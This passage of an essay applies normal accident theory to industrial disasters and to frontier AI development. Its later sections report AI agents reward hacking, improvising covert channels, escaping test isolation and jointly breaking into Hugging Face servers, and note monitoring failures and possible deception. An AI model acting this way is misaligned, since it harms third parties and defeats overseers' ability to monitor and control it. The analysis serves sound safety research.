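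Many safety programs encourage junior staff to speak up. This can work when a superior is unaware of a problem, but it is less useful when the superior knows about it and has reasons to go ahead. Dekker and Nyce point out that a trainee surgeon who challenges a senior surgeon will still need that surgeon's letter of recommendation. A hospital that wants trainees to speak freely would also have to change how it promotes them.

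Silbey's critique is less persuasive against the original idea of safety culture, which included duties for governments and boards, and against Reason, who worked mainly on organizational rules. She acknowledges that talk of culture need not focus on workers. One can check whether it does in a particular company by comparing what the company asks of its staff with what it is willing to change in its budgets, schedules and staffing.

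### Texas City

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005, allows such a comparison. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured at least 170.

In May 2005, BP's interim report blamed the unit's managers for poor leadership and its workers for not following procedures. The company's final report that December described the refinery as a workplace that lacked trust, motivation and a sense of purpose, though it also criticized management for failing to set clear safety priorities.

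An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then examined BP's five American refineries. In 2007 it reported that BP had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that the refineries were safe. The company had neglected process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, and had not always provided enough resources for it. But the panel did not find enough evidence to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety projects.

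The Chemical Safety Board, whose final report also appeared in 2007, connected the disaster more directly to cost-cutting by BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco. BP had ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed costs after the two companies merged. On the day of the accident, an instrument showed the liquid level in the tower falling while it was rising, and some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. A campaign to improve attitudes would not have repaired the instrument or given the operators a rest.

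The Baker Panel also wrote at length about culture, but it held BP's board and top executives responsible for it. Texas City therefore supports a narrower version of Silbey's claim. A focus on culture can lead investigators to hold a company's leaders responsible, but in this case that happened fully only after outsiders took over the inquiry.

### Does power replace the theory?

Texas City was not a system accident in Perrow's sense, since engineers know what happens when a tower overflows near an ignition source. Institute and the Torrey Canyon do not clearly qualify either. This is a problem because the best evidence for Perrow's claims about power comes from accidents that his theory of complexity and coupling was not designed to explain.

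As part of a wider attack on normal accident theory, Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that attempts to expand it by adding interest groups and power "actually replace rather than expand the theory."

The two explanations make different predictions. If complexity and coupling cause accidents, even a generous and honest owner will eventually have one. If the cause is an owner who profits from risks that others bear, stricter liability, a stronger union or a new owner should reduce accidents even with the same equipment. An account based on power also doesn't need Perrow's grid, and others had proposed one. *Barry Turner* quotes Turner's view that people who study disasters must also chart how power is distributed.

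Power was already part of Perrow's theory in the original book, which included the shipping chapter, so he did not add it later to rescue the theory. CAIDA, an internet research group, reproduces a passage from the 1999 edition in which he calls risky technologies "systems that elites have constructed," which people can therefore change or abandon. Power can also explain how a system becomes complex and tightly coupled. The Torrey Canyon's schedule and the design of Babcock & Wilcox's reactors both removed slack to save money.

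Hopkins is therefore right that Perrow offers two theories, but wrong that one must replace the other. Complexity and coupling explain why some accidents happen despite everyone's best efforts, while power helps explain why the system was built that way and why nobody has changed it. But someone who switches between the theories, blaming complexity when managers were careful and elites when managers were careless, can explain every accident and would never discover if either theory were wrong.

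### Who can stop a frontier AI developer

The same questions arise at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their executives decide how fast to proceed, and an accident could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

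The change has a reasonable defense. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may come from developers who take less care, and the public may be no safer. Perrow's study of shipping supports part of this argument, because a single owner who slows down for safety may lose business to faster ones.

But the new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut testing short. A rival's progress now affects Anthropic's decision much as the tide affected the captain of the Torrey Canyon. If the defense is right, companies cannot solve this problem separately, and somebody outside them needs the power to make them all stop.

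The White House accord of September 29, 2026, does not create that power. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding," but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

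An outside auditor could still help by finding problems that employees have missed or are afraid to report. But the accord gives the auditor no legal power to halt a training run if the company disagrees. OSHA had more authority at Institute, where it could impose a fine, and the company still broke its promise.

Developers sometimes stop work voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but OpenAI itself decided when the problem was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders can have more confidence in such decisions if someone who gains nothing from the next model has to agree before work restarts.

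### The person who clicks "approve"

Companies that use AI agents often promise that a human will approve important actions. Human approval may prevent some accidents, but it also creates a new operator to blame.

Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argues in an opinion piece for Military Times that giving a person no job except approving a machine's actions is a design failure. People cannot concentrate for long when almost nothing happens, and they gradually lose the skills needed to notice a mistake. He compares the arrangement to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It often stopped with an unclear error message, and the operator had to press "P" to continue, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators learned to press the key automatically. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them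 fatal. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

The workload alone can make careful approval impossible. Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve 400 actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous request arrives about once every 25 working days. Reading each request for two minutes would take more than 13 hours a day, so the employee has to skim. When the employee approves a dangerous request, the log will record their name and the time of approval, giving investigators who want to stop at operator error all the evidence they need.

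People can also blame the machine. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to calling an agent "autonomous" when it does harm, because the word seems to explain the event without identifying anyone responsible. If an agent deletes a company's database, someone designed its training, someone gave it permission to delete files, and someone decided to deploy it. Medsker and Virmani also warn that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on largely unseen workers, including junior operators on short contracts, who may be held liable when something goes wrong.

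Even a distracted reviewer will catch some errors, so Dickerson goes too far when he suggests that an illusory check is always worse than none. Approval can be a real safeguard if requests are rare, the reviewer has enough time and information, and refusing carries no penalty. An employee who approves one database deletion a week can find out what the database contains and whether there is a copy. Companies could record how many requests each reviewer handled, how long each request took and what the screen showed. Investigators could then distinguish a careless reviewer from one whose employer had made careful review impossible.

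## How the theory has been tested and criticized

Perrow acknowledged that his grid of complexity and coupling might be circular. In a footnote on air traffic control that Leveson and colleagues quote, he wrote that he might have placed systems on the grid according to a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If he did, the grid fits the accident record because he used that record to place the systems.

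Perrow developed his scheme from the same cases it was supposed to explain, and he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". He thought researchers could test the scheme by examining systems he had not used, defining the concepts more rigorously, and moving systems to different places on the grid.

### What a fair test needs

To test the theory, researchers have to measure complexity and coupling without looking at accidents. The markers in *Normal Accidents* are a starting point, because an engineer can check many of them in a plant that has never had an accident. The engineer can count the valves that depend on a single air line, for example, or calculate how long a steam generator takes to boil dry. Markers such as limited understanding require more judgment. Two engineers who did not know a plant's history could score it separately, and if their scores differed widely, the measure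 would be useless for a test.

Testing the theory also requires comparing systems with similar hazards. Perrow noticed that bakeries transform materials, as chemical plants do, but are not dangerous, and he attributed this difference to bakeries' linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues object that comparing likelihoods makes sense only if one asks "likelihood of what?" A bakery could be extremely complex and still not poison a town, because it contains no toxic gas. If refineries have more disasters than bakeries, the reason may be what they contain rather than how their parts interact.

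Comparing accident rates across industries requires a common unit and period. Suppose airlines have one serious accident per million flights and make 30 million flights a year, while 400 nuclear plants have one per 1,000 plant-years. The airlines would have 30 accidents a year and the nuclear industry one every two and a half years, but this doesn't show which technology is safer, because one rate is per flight and the other per plant-year. Comparisons are easier within one industry, where researchers can use the same unit for every plant.

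Even within an industry, disasters are too rare to study directly, so researchers have to count smaller events instead. Observing seventy refineries for five years provides 350 refinery-years of data. If there were one disaster per 1,000 refinery-years, researchers would have a 70 percent chance of seeing none.

### Wolf's refineries

The main attempt to test the theory is Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries* (2001). Wolf observed that the theory had rarely been tested since 1984. He scored the complexity of American refineries and compared the scores with their accidental releases of hazardous substances. He titled his follow-up paper *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), and its subtitle names complexity as a predictor of reliability.

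The design avoids much of the grid's problems, because refineries have similar hazards and Wolf did not have to guess their complexity from their accidents. But a release may be an ordinary component failure, such as a leak from a corroded pipe, rather than a system accident. A finding that complex refineries have more releases therefore supports only part of Perrow's claim.

Plant size also makes the theory hard to test, because larger plants can have more accidents even if their units don't interact. If each process unit independently averages one release every five years, a refinery with 10 units averages two releases a year and one with 40 units averages eight. The number of pairs of units, however, rises from 45 to 780. If interactions cause many of the releases, releases should increase faster than the number of units, and researchers testing Perrow's theory should look for that pattern.

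Age may matter too. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes Hopkins on a study of American refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest, because owners had made them more complex by modifying them over the years. Old equipment may leak more often even if its connections are simple, so a researcher would have to compare refineries of similar age to isolate the effect of complexity.

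Wolf's 2002 paper dealt mainly with coupling. In a sample of 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997, he found a relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases (*p* = .01). If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would turn up in about one sample in 100. The relationship need not be very strong, because with 70 refineries a simple correlation of 0.31 would produce this *p*-value while accounting for only about 9 percent of the variation in releases.

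Wolf suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. This idea fits the Torrey Canyon and the reactors at Three Mile Island. But budgets also affect staffing, maintenance and the age of equipment, so the result does not separate the effect of coupling from the effects of these other factors.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study of 70 refineries over the same years, reports the same relationship after controlling for complexity and coupling. It also reports a surprising result: a refinery's capital spending on health, safety and the environment had no significant relationship with its releases or injuries. General slack may protect a refinery better than special safety projects do. Refineries may also spend more after accidents, which would hide a real benefit.

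In *Authority structure and industrial accidents* (2001), on the chemical industry, the sociologist Sicco van As examined organizations rather than technology. He distinguished control, which means correcting departures from a preset standard, from management, in which people have to plan without one, and thought this distinction mattered for safety. He found several significant correlations between an organization's authority structure and how prone it was to accidents. However, he counted mistakes and dangerous attitudes as part of accident-proneness. Perrow's critics and defenders disagree about whether fewer mistakes would prevent system accidents, so a measure that already includes mistakes cannot show which side is right.

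### Why airliners have so few accidents

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's grid fails even a casual comparison with accident records. He placed aircraft, nuclear weapons and military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems, which should therefore have high accident rates. Yet airliners seldom crash, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining is relatively low on the grid but has historically been very dangerous. The critics say the same of oil refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing.

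Airliners are the best of these counterexamples. The record of nuclear weapons accidents is too short to show that a detonation is unlikely, and chemical plants do not belong on the list because Perrow himself classed them among the most dangerous systems. Mining is a poor counterexample because Perrow was predicting system accidents, and most rockfalls are not system accidents.

The same distinction limits the argument about airliners. One industry could have 100 accidents per million hours of work, including one system accident, while another had 10, including five system accidents. The first would have ten times as many accidents overall, but the second would have five times as many system accidents, as Perrow would expect if it were more complex and tightly coupled. The critics do not count system accidents separately, which they would have to do to refute him.

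Leveson and colleagues' explanation for the mismatch is more valuable than the mismatch itself. Perrow gave each industry a single position on his grid, but engineers decide how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. They also distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as coupling in time and through shared data, which need different protections. Leveson and colleagues think American nuclear power misled Perrow, because one basic design had historically been mandatory there. This is hard to reconcile with the very different boil-dry times that Perrow reported for reactors from different manufacturers. But those differences support their main point, because Perrow put all of these reactors in the same place on the grid.

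A defender of Perrow could answer that airliners have become more loosely coupled since he wrote, but would have to point to design changes, as Leveson and colleagues do for air traffic control.

Scoring individual designs would therefore solve much of the problem that Perrow identified in his footnote. It would also complicate his advice, because a government can ban nuclear power by law, but if the danger depends on the design, somebody has to examine each reactor.

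### Scope, definitions and Three Mile Island

Hopkins criticizes the theory more broadly in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argues that it applies to a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, and that it is of little use for policy.

Perrow agreed that system accidents are rare, and so far they have not done enough of the harm to deserve most of the attention. He did not consider Bhopal or Chernobyl a system accident, and in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies* he excluded Fukushima too. Three Mile Island, his main example, had no detectable effect on health. He could reply that he was worried about what a system accident could do, which is reasonable for nuclear weapons because nobody can wait for the evidence. But on the record to date, governments that want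 to prevent industrial disasters should start with ordinary, avoidable failures.

Leveson and colleagues also raise a serious objection to Perrow's definitions. His two kinds of accident differ only in whether people could have anticipated how the failures were linked, which depends on whom one asks and when. Once engineers have published the sequence of failures behind a system accident, an identical accident at another plant would belong in the other category because people could have anticipated it. They also note that, under Perrow's definition, a disaster that killed hundreds of people without damaging any part of the system would not be an accident.

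Researchers could easily add harm to people to the definition. Anticipation is harder to define, but they could count a combination of failures as anticipated if it appeared in the plant's hazard analyses, procedures or training before the accident. By that standard, Three Mile Island was a system accident. But every accident at a careless company that never analyzed its hazards would also count as one.

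In a 2001 article, Hopkins argued that Three Mile Island was a failure of management rather than a normal accident, because the industry had ignored warnings, including a similar event at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier.

A rough calculation supports Perrow's reply about hindsight. At about 3,000 reports a year, the industry would have filed some 4,500 between the two accidents. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones would have raised about 225 false alarms. This is a good defense of the regulator, which had to search all the reports, but a weaker one of Babcock & Wilcox, which had its own engineer's memo.

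Hopkins is therefore right that management failed, but good management might not have been enough. A prompt warning would probably have prevented this accident, but the company later reversed its instructions, which suggests that operators would still have had no reliable way to understand the next one.

His complaint that the theory has little policy relevance is less convincing. The automatic shutdown that Babcock & Wilcox added after the accident is the kind of decoupling Perrow recommends, and it was useful whether or not the accident met Perrow's definition. Engineers might have added it without Perrow, though. Leveson and colleagues observe that engineers already understood that complexity and coupling increase risk, and had methods for reducing both.

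### Do the two schools make different predictions?

Leveson and colleagues ask whether the record of plane crashes can prove either theory. A crash does not prove Perrow right, nor does the decline in crashes prove the high-reliability theorists right. Perrow predicts that an accident will happen eventually, and no safe record is long enough to refute that. The high-reliability theorists identify their organizations by their good records, so an organization that has a disaster no longer qualifies and does not count against the theory.

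Studying only organizations with good safety records also makes it impossible to tell which practices produced those records. If 90 of the 100 safest companies hold a daily safety meeting, that doesn't show the meetings work, because 90 of the 100 most dangerous companies might hold them too.

In 2009 Samir Shrivastava and colleagues proposed to reconcile the theories by taking time into account. Time did matter at Three Mile Island. Staff had two days to notice the closed emergency valves and the industry had 18 months to circulate a warning, so better habits could have helped before the accident. In the first few minutes of the accident, staff had very little time to think, and the plant's design mattered more.

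Perrow rejected the proposal. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, the reply by Shrivastava and colleagues, he thought their analysis of time was mistaken and that high-reliability theory could not explain the particular accidents his theory covered. He preferred to keep normal accident theory alongside the others. He also suggested that the misuse of power in bureaucracies could explain some accidents.

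A division of labor over time is sensible, but it leaves one disagreement in place. Perrow expects a floor under the accident rate of complex, tightly coupled systems, while an ambitious version of high-reliability theory implies that an excellent organization can reduce the rate almost as far as it could in a simple system. The following rates per 1,000 plant-years are invented, but they show how the predictions differ:

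| System | Poor organization | Excellent organization |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and loosely coupled | 4 | 1 |
| Complex and tightly coupled, if Perrow is right | 8 | 5 |
| Complex and tightly coupled, if high-reliability theory is right | 8 | 1 |

Both theories predict that good organization helps, so confirming this would not decide between them. Researchers would have to study excellent organizations that run complex, tightly coupled plants. With the rates above, 100 such plants observed for ten years would have about five accidents if Perrow is right and one if he is wrong. Counting three or more accidents as support for Perrow would lead to the wrong conclusion about 12 percent of the time if he is right and 8 percent if he is wrong. With rates a tenth as high, researchers would need ten times as many plant-years. They would also have to identify the excellent organizations beforehand,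 without using their accident records.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control over how a system's parts behave together, whether or not any of them has failed. Engineers traditionally describe an accident as a chain of failures. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of a tank in which water causes corrosion, the corrosion weakens the metal, and pressure bursts it. Perrow's system accidents are more complicated, but they too begin with failed parts.

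Her method begins with the losses people want to avoid and works back to safety constraints, which are conditions that must always hold. For example, the power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage source is open, and aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. The analyst then identifies the controller that enforces each constraint, which can be a person, a computer, a company or a regulator. A controller needs a way to act, feedback on the results, and an accurate model of the process, which for a person is a mental picture.

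At Three Mile Island, the constraint was that water must cover the core. The operators could enforce it with the injection pumps, but they had no direct feedback about the water in the core, and their model of what the pressurizer level meant was false. The remedies that follow from this analysis are better feedback and a better model, and identifying them does not require deciding whether the accident was normal.

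The same pattern repeats at higher levels. Managers give a project its safety policy, standards and resources, and they need status reports, risk assessments and incident reports in return. A regulator controls the company in much the same way. Leveson and colleagues describe a health minister who receives no reports of bad water in a town, believes the supply is safe, and makes decisions on that basis. Problems can also arise when two controllers share responsibility for a process, because each may assume that the other is acting.

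Controls weaken over time, so the analyst also studies possible causes, such as budget cuts or deadline pressure. By the time an accident happens, the controls may have weakened so much that almost any small event could have started it.

Leveson keeps Perrow's view that interactions cause accidents and that complexity and coupling make them harder to control, but she rejects his classification of whole industries and his conclusion that accidents in some of them are inevitable. This does not mean she expects perfection. In *Safety III* (2020), she writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything could be foreseen and prevented. Perrow could accept that statement, but they disagree about how much risk remains after good engineering, which someone has to estimate for each system.

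Leveson keeps the high-reliability theorists' attention to organizations and to the need to learn from incidents, which she treats as feedback. She also includes shared values, because they influence behavior, as procedures and supervision do. But she does not expect front-line workers to improvise safely unless they have information about the whole system or engineers have decoupled their part of it. Cowley and Denyer (2016), in *The Safety Leadership Paradox*, see a conflict between the discipline and hierarchy implicit in her approach and the improvisation that Weick valued. Leveson and colleagues deny that control has to mean military command. Still, somebody has to decide which constraints workers may never break, and Perrow's dilemma arises again whenever following one of them would cause harm.

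The evidence that the approach prevents accidents is limited. Leveson and colleagues have applied it to the space shuttle program, missile defense, drug safety and outpatient surgery, which shows that analysts can use it on real organizations but not that those organizations became safer. In one simulation of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, trying to speed up development greatly reduced safety and, because it led to extra rework, shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and no one has compared the two strategies in the actual program.

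The best practical example of Leveson's theory is the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which is older than the theory. The program aims to keep submarines from flooding and to make sure they can recover if they do. Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no submarine had been lost through a failure of its hull in the program's 45 years. But SUBSAFE has one narrow goal, which rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals, since a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission. The Navy also has no competitors that could put it out of business. Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organizations could copy the program without major changes.

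## Whether frontier AI systems are complex and tightly coupled

Leveson and colleagues object to giving a whole industry one position on Perrow's grid, and the same objection applies to giving "AI" one position. A frontier developer trains a model, connects it to tools so that it can act as an agent, and runs a research operation that builds the next model. These activities differ a great deal, especially in coupling, so each needs its own assessment.

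### Earlier applications of Perrow to AI

Researchers applied normal accident theory to AI before agents came into wide use. Maas did so in 2018, in a paper on regulating "normal AI accidents", and Chan did in 2021. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combined the theory with high-reliability theory. One of its examples is "bursting", a fault that appeared as computer control systems grew more complex in the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings to suit the machine it runs. During a long calm period, it gets too little varied information to set them correctly, so the settings drift until the machine suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, the controller corrects itself, and the machine settles down. An operator who didn't know about bursting would look for a broken part, even though no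 part had failed.

Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. The database contains only events that somebody noticed and reported, but this finding suggests that accidents deserve at least as much study as deliberate misuse.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's grid as already complex but "not tightly coupled", because few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected this to change, and a normal accident to be only a matter of time once it did. They were right about the change, since developers now run large numbers of agents that pass work to one another.

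However, they use "coupling" more broadly than Perrow did. One of their examples is a child who orders toys through a voice assistant without the parents realizing. The assistant was connected to a credit card, but a family can usually cancel or return an order, so there was plenty of slack. Connections between systems make tight coupling possible, but whether it is present depends on how much time people have to step in.

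### The model, the agents and the research operation

The following table applies Perrow's markers of complexity and coupling to each level. Like Perrow's own placements, these are judgments and not measurements.

| | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Complex. One set of parameters serves every task, and nobody can reliably predict from it how the model will behave in a new situation. | Loose. An answer has no effect until a person or a program acts on it. |
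| Agents and tools in use | Complex. Agents choose tools as they work, and different companies control different parts. | Loose to tight, depending on whether anyone can check an action before other systems respond to it. |
| Developer's research operation | Complex. Training runs and tests share services, and training can carry a flaw from one into another. | Intermediate. Managers can halt work for weeks, but errors can spread between runs before anyone notices. |

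The trained model is the clearest example of what Perrow called limited understanding. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bianchi and colleagues contrast modern translation software with older programs, which worked in separate steps that developers could check. A single network now does the whole job, without those separate steps where developers could catch an error. Williams and Yampolskiy note that changing one pixel can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Because every task uses the same parameters, training a model for one task can change its behavior on others. OpenAI trained its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and now believes this training led some of them to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off.

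A model by itself is loosely coupled. If a chatbot gives a bad answer, the user can ignore it or ask again, and nothing else happens in the meantime.

Coupling can tighten once a model's output triggers actions. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot at a company. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company's server attaches a crisis plan. The language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and a formal report goes on file. Every component worked as intended, but together they turned a moment of stress into a workplace case. The system is loosely coupled if a counselor reads the report before anyone acts on it, and tightly coupled if the software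 sends it directly to the employee's manager.

Neumann and Singh add that each company usually sees only its own part of the chain, and that agents make the chain harder to study because they assemble a new one for each task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by who governs the agents. One organization may govern them all, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can redesign a system it governs alone, but when its agents deal with other companies' agents, failures can arise that "no single organisation's controls can reach".

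Perrow classed research and development firms with universities, as complex but loosely coupled. AI developers still have much of the slack that loose coupling provides. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards, a delay that is not possible when a reactor core is losing water.

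Other features of the research operation also make it more complex and tightly coupled. In reinforcement learning, software rewards successful attempts, which makes the behavior behind them more common. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a program, had gained access to the stored original and copied it. The agent earned a high reward, which reinforced the cheating. A weakness in one training exercise can therefore teach the model a habit that reappears in a test that different staff designed.

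Developers also use models to check models, which exposes them to common-cause failures. The investigators behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation ran the same model. The investigators warned that the agents doing the analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

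### A measure of how errors spread

Researchers can put a rough number on the coupling between agents by borrowing a calculation from the study of epidemics. Suppose each agent passes its work to *k* others, and each recipient accepts an error in that work with probability *q*. An agent with an error then passes it on to *kq* others on average. If *kq* is below 1, each round of errors is smaller than the last, and the average total, counting the first agent, is

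1 + *kq* + (*kq*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *kq*)

With *k* = 5 and *q* = 0.15, *kq* is 0.75 and the average total is 1/0.25, or 4 agents. With *q* = 0.25, *kq* is 1.25, and the error spreads until no new agents are left.

| | *q* = 0.15 | *q* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average newly affected in round 5 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Average newly affected in round 10 | 0.06 | 9.3 |
| Average total after 10 rounds | 3.8 | 43 |
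| Average total after 20 rounds | 4.0 | 430 |

A small change in how carefully agents check each other's work can thus determine whether a failure stays local or becomes general. Reducing the number of connections is just as effective at keeping it local. If *q* stays at 0.25 but each agent passes its work to three others instead of five, *kq* is again 0.75 and the average total is again 4.

The value of *q* depends partly on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can test the result and errors show up quickly. Long-range planning has no such test, and early errors compound. A group of agents that is safely below the threshold when writing code could therefore be above it when planning a strategy.

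Watching a few errors die out does not prove that *kq* is below 1. When *q* is 0.25, about 55 percent of errors still die out by chance because the first few recipients happen to reject them. The chance that three separate errors all die out is about 17 percent. A developer could therefore see three small, harmless episodes and wrongly conclude that its agents contain errors well.

The formula also assumes that each agent judges the error independently, which is doubtful when they all run the same model. Suppose every copy of the model accepts the same 15 percent of errors and rejects the rest. The average *q* is still 0.15, so the formula predicts 4 affected agents. But among 1,000 connected agents, the true average would be about 151, because 15 percent of errors would reach them all. Using different models to check each other would help prevent such common-cause failures, for the same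 reason that aircraft measure their altitude in several ways.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI reduced the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but some discovered they could communicate through a shared service. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

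OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of those involved were running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Most of these agents had impossible or very difficult tasks. Many had already found the correct answers by a forbidden shortcut. Their written reasoning indicates that they expected the scoring software to reject those answers and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scoring worked. METR used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

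The attack also provides a rare measurement of how behavior spreads. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack took shape and had been there for at least four hours. More than 90 percent of them soon joined the attack. If *q* is 0.9, *kq* stays below 1 only if each agent passes its work to no more than one other. On a message board every reader can see every post, so with 533 readers *kq* would be about 480.

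These figures exaggerate how easily a randomly chosen agent would have joined. The 533 agents had already spent hours cooperating on ways to cheat, and each saw many messages about the attack. The vast majority of the agents that OpenAI started never used this board. A few of those that used it refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Still, once agents had joined the group, their individual judgment slowed the spread very little. METR found that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

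The attack was much slower than the loss of water at Three Mile Island. An agent posted the first message on the main board on July 8, and the break-in began three days later. In a reactor control room, three days would be a lot of slack. OpenAI did not use that time because nobody responsible for stopping the agents knew what the agents were doing. On July 17, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

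Coupling therefore depends on how quickly people notice a disturbance as well as how quickly it spreads. The same agents would have been loosely coupled if somebody had been watching them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident and knew what to look for. It had not run such monitoring on these tests, although it already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents.

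### What nobody foresaw and what managers missed

In its report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. None of these conditions was rare, though the description sounds like Perrow's definition of a system accident.

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, there were 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. If OpenAI assigned the tasks evenly, thousands of agents were working on these unsolved tasks. These tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI deliberately trains its models to be persistent. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

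The warnings became stronger over time:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team that saw this did not get the warning to the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
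| July 5 | Evidence that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | Staff shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses they had found and later rebuilt it |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

Perrow defended the people who overlooked the warnings before Three Mile Island by arguing that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. That defense is reasonable for the team that saw one odd episode in May, but it is much weaker for July 5, when the shared service had failed completely and investigators had found the intruders' traces. OpenAI could have kept the tests closed until it understood who had taken control and why. Axios summarized the report as showing that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier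 response.

Some of what happened was hard to foresee. OpenAI's repair after July 5 addressed exposed credentials and a route to administrator-level control. The leaders of the repair did not know about the message board, which the rebuilding erased only as a side effect. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorized communication became more common over one of the model's training runs. Cleaning the service could not remove what the model had learned. A mechanic who repairs a valve does not expect the rest of the plant to recreate the fault, but here a flaw in the research operation had changed the model, which then reproduced the flaw in a new form.

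OpenAI also seems not to have expected agents with different tasks to take up a common goal. Some gave up their own chance of success so that others could learn from the result. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without authorization, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating the message as permission. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed this behavior, because it depended on the other agents.

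Management failure therefore best explains why the attack happened, and unforeseen interaction best explains its size and form. If OpenAI had kept the tests closed after July 5, there would have been no attack on July 11. If the agents had remained separate, a few might have broken the rules, but hundreds would not have pooled their discoveries. The May episode comes closer to being a system accident than the July attack does, if the test is whether the combination appeared in anyone's hazard analysis or procedures beforehand. By July, staff had seen most of the elements together, although not an attack on this scale.

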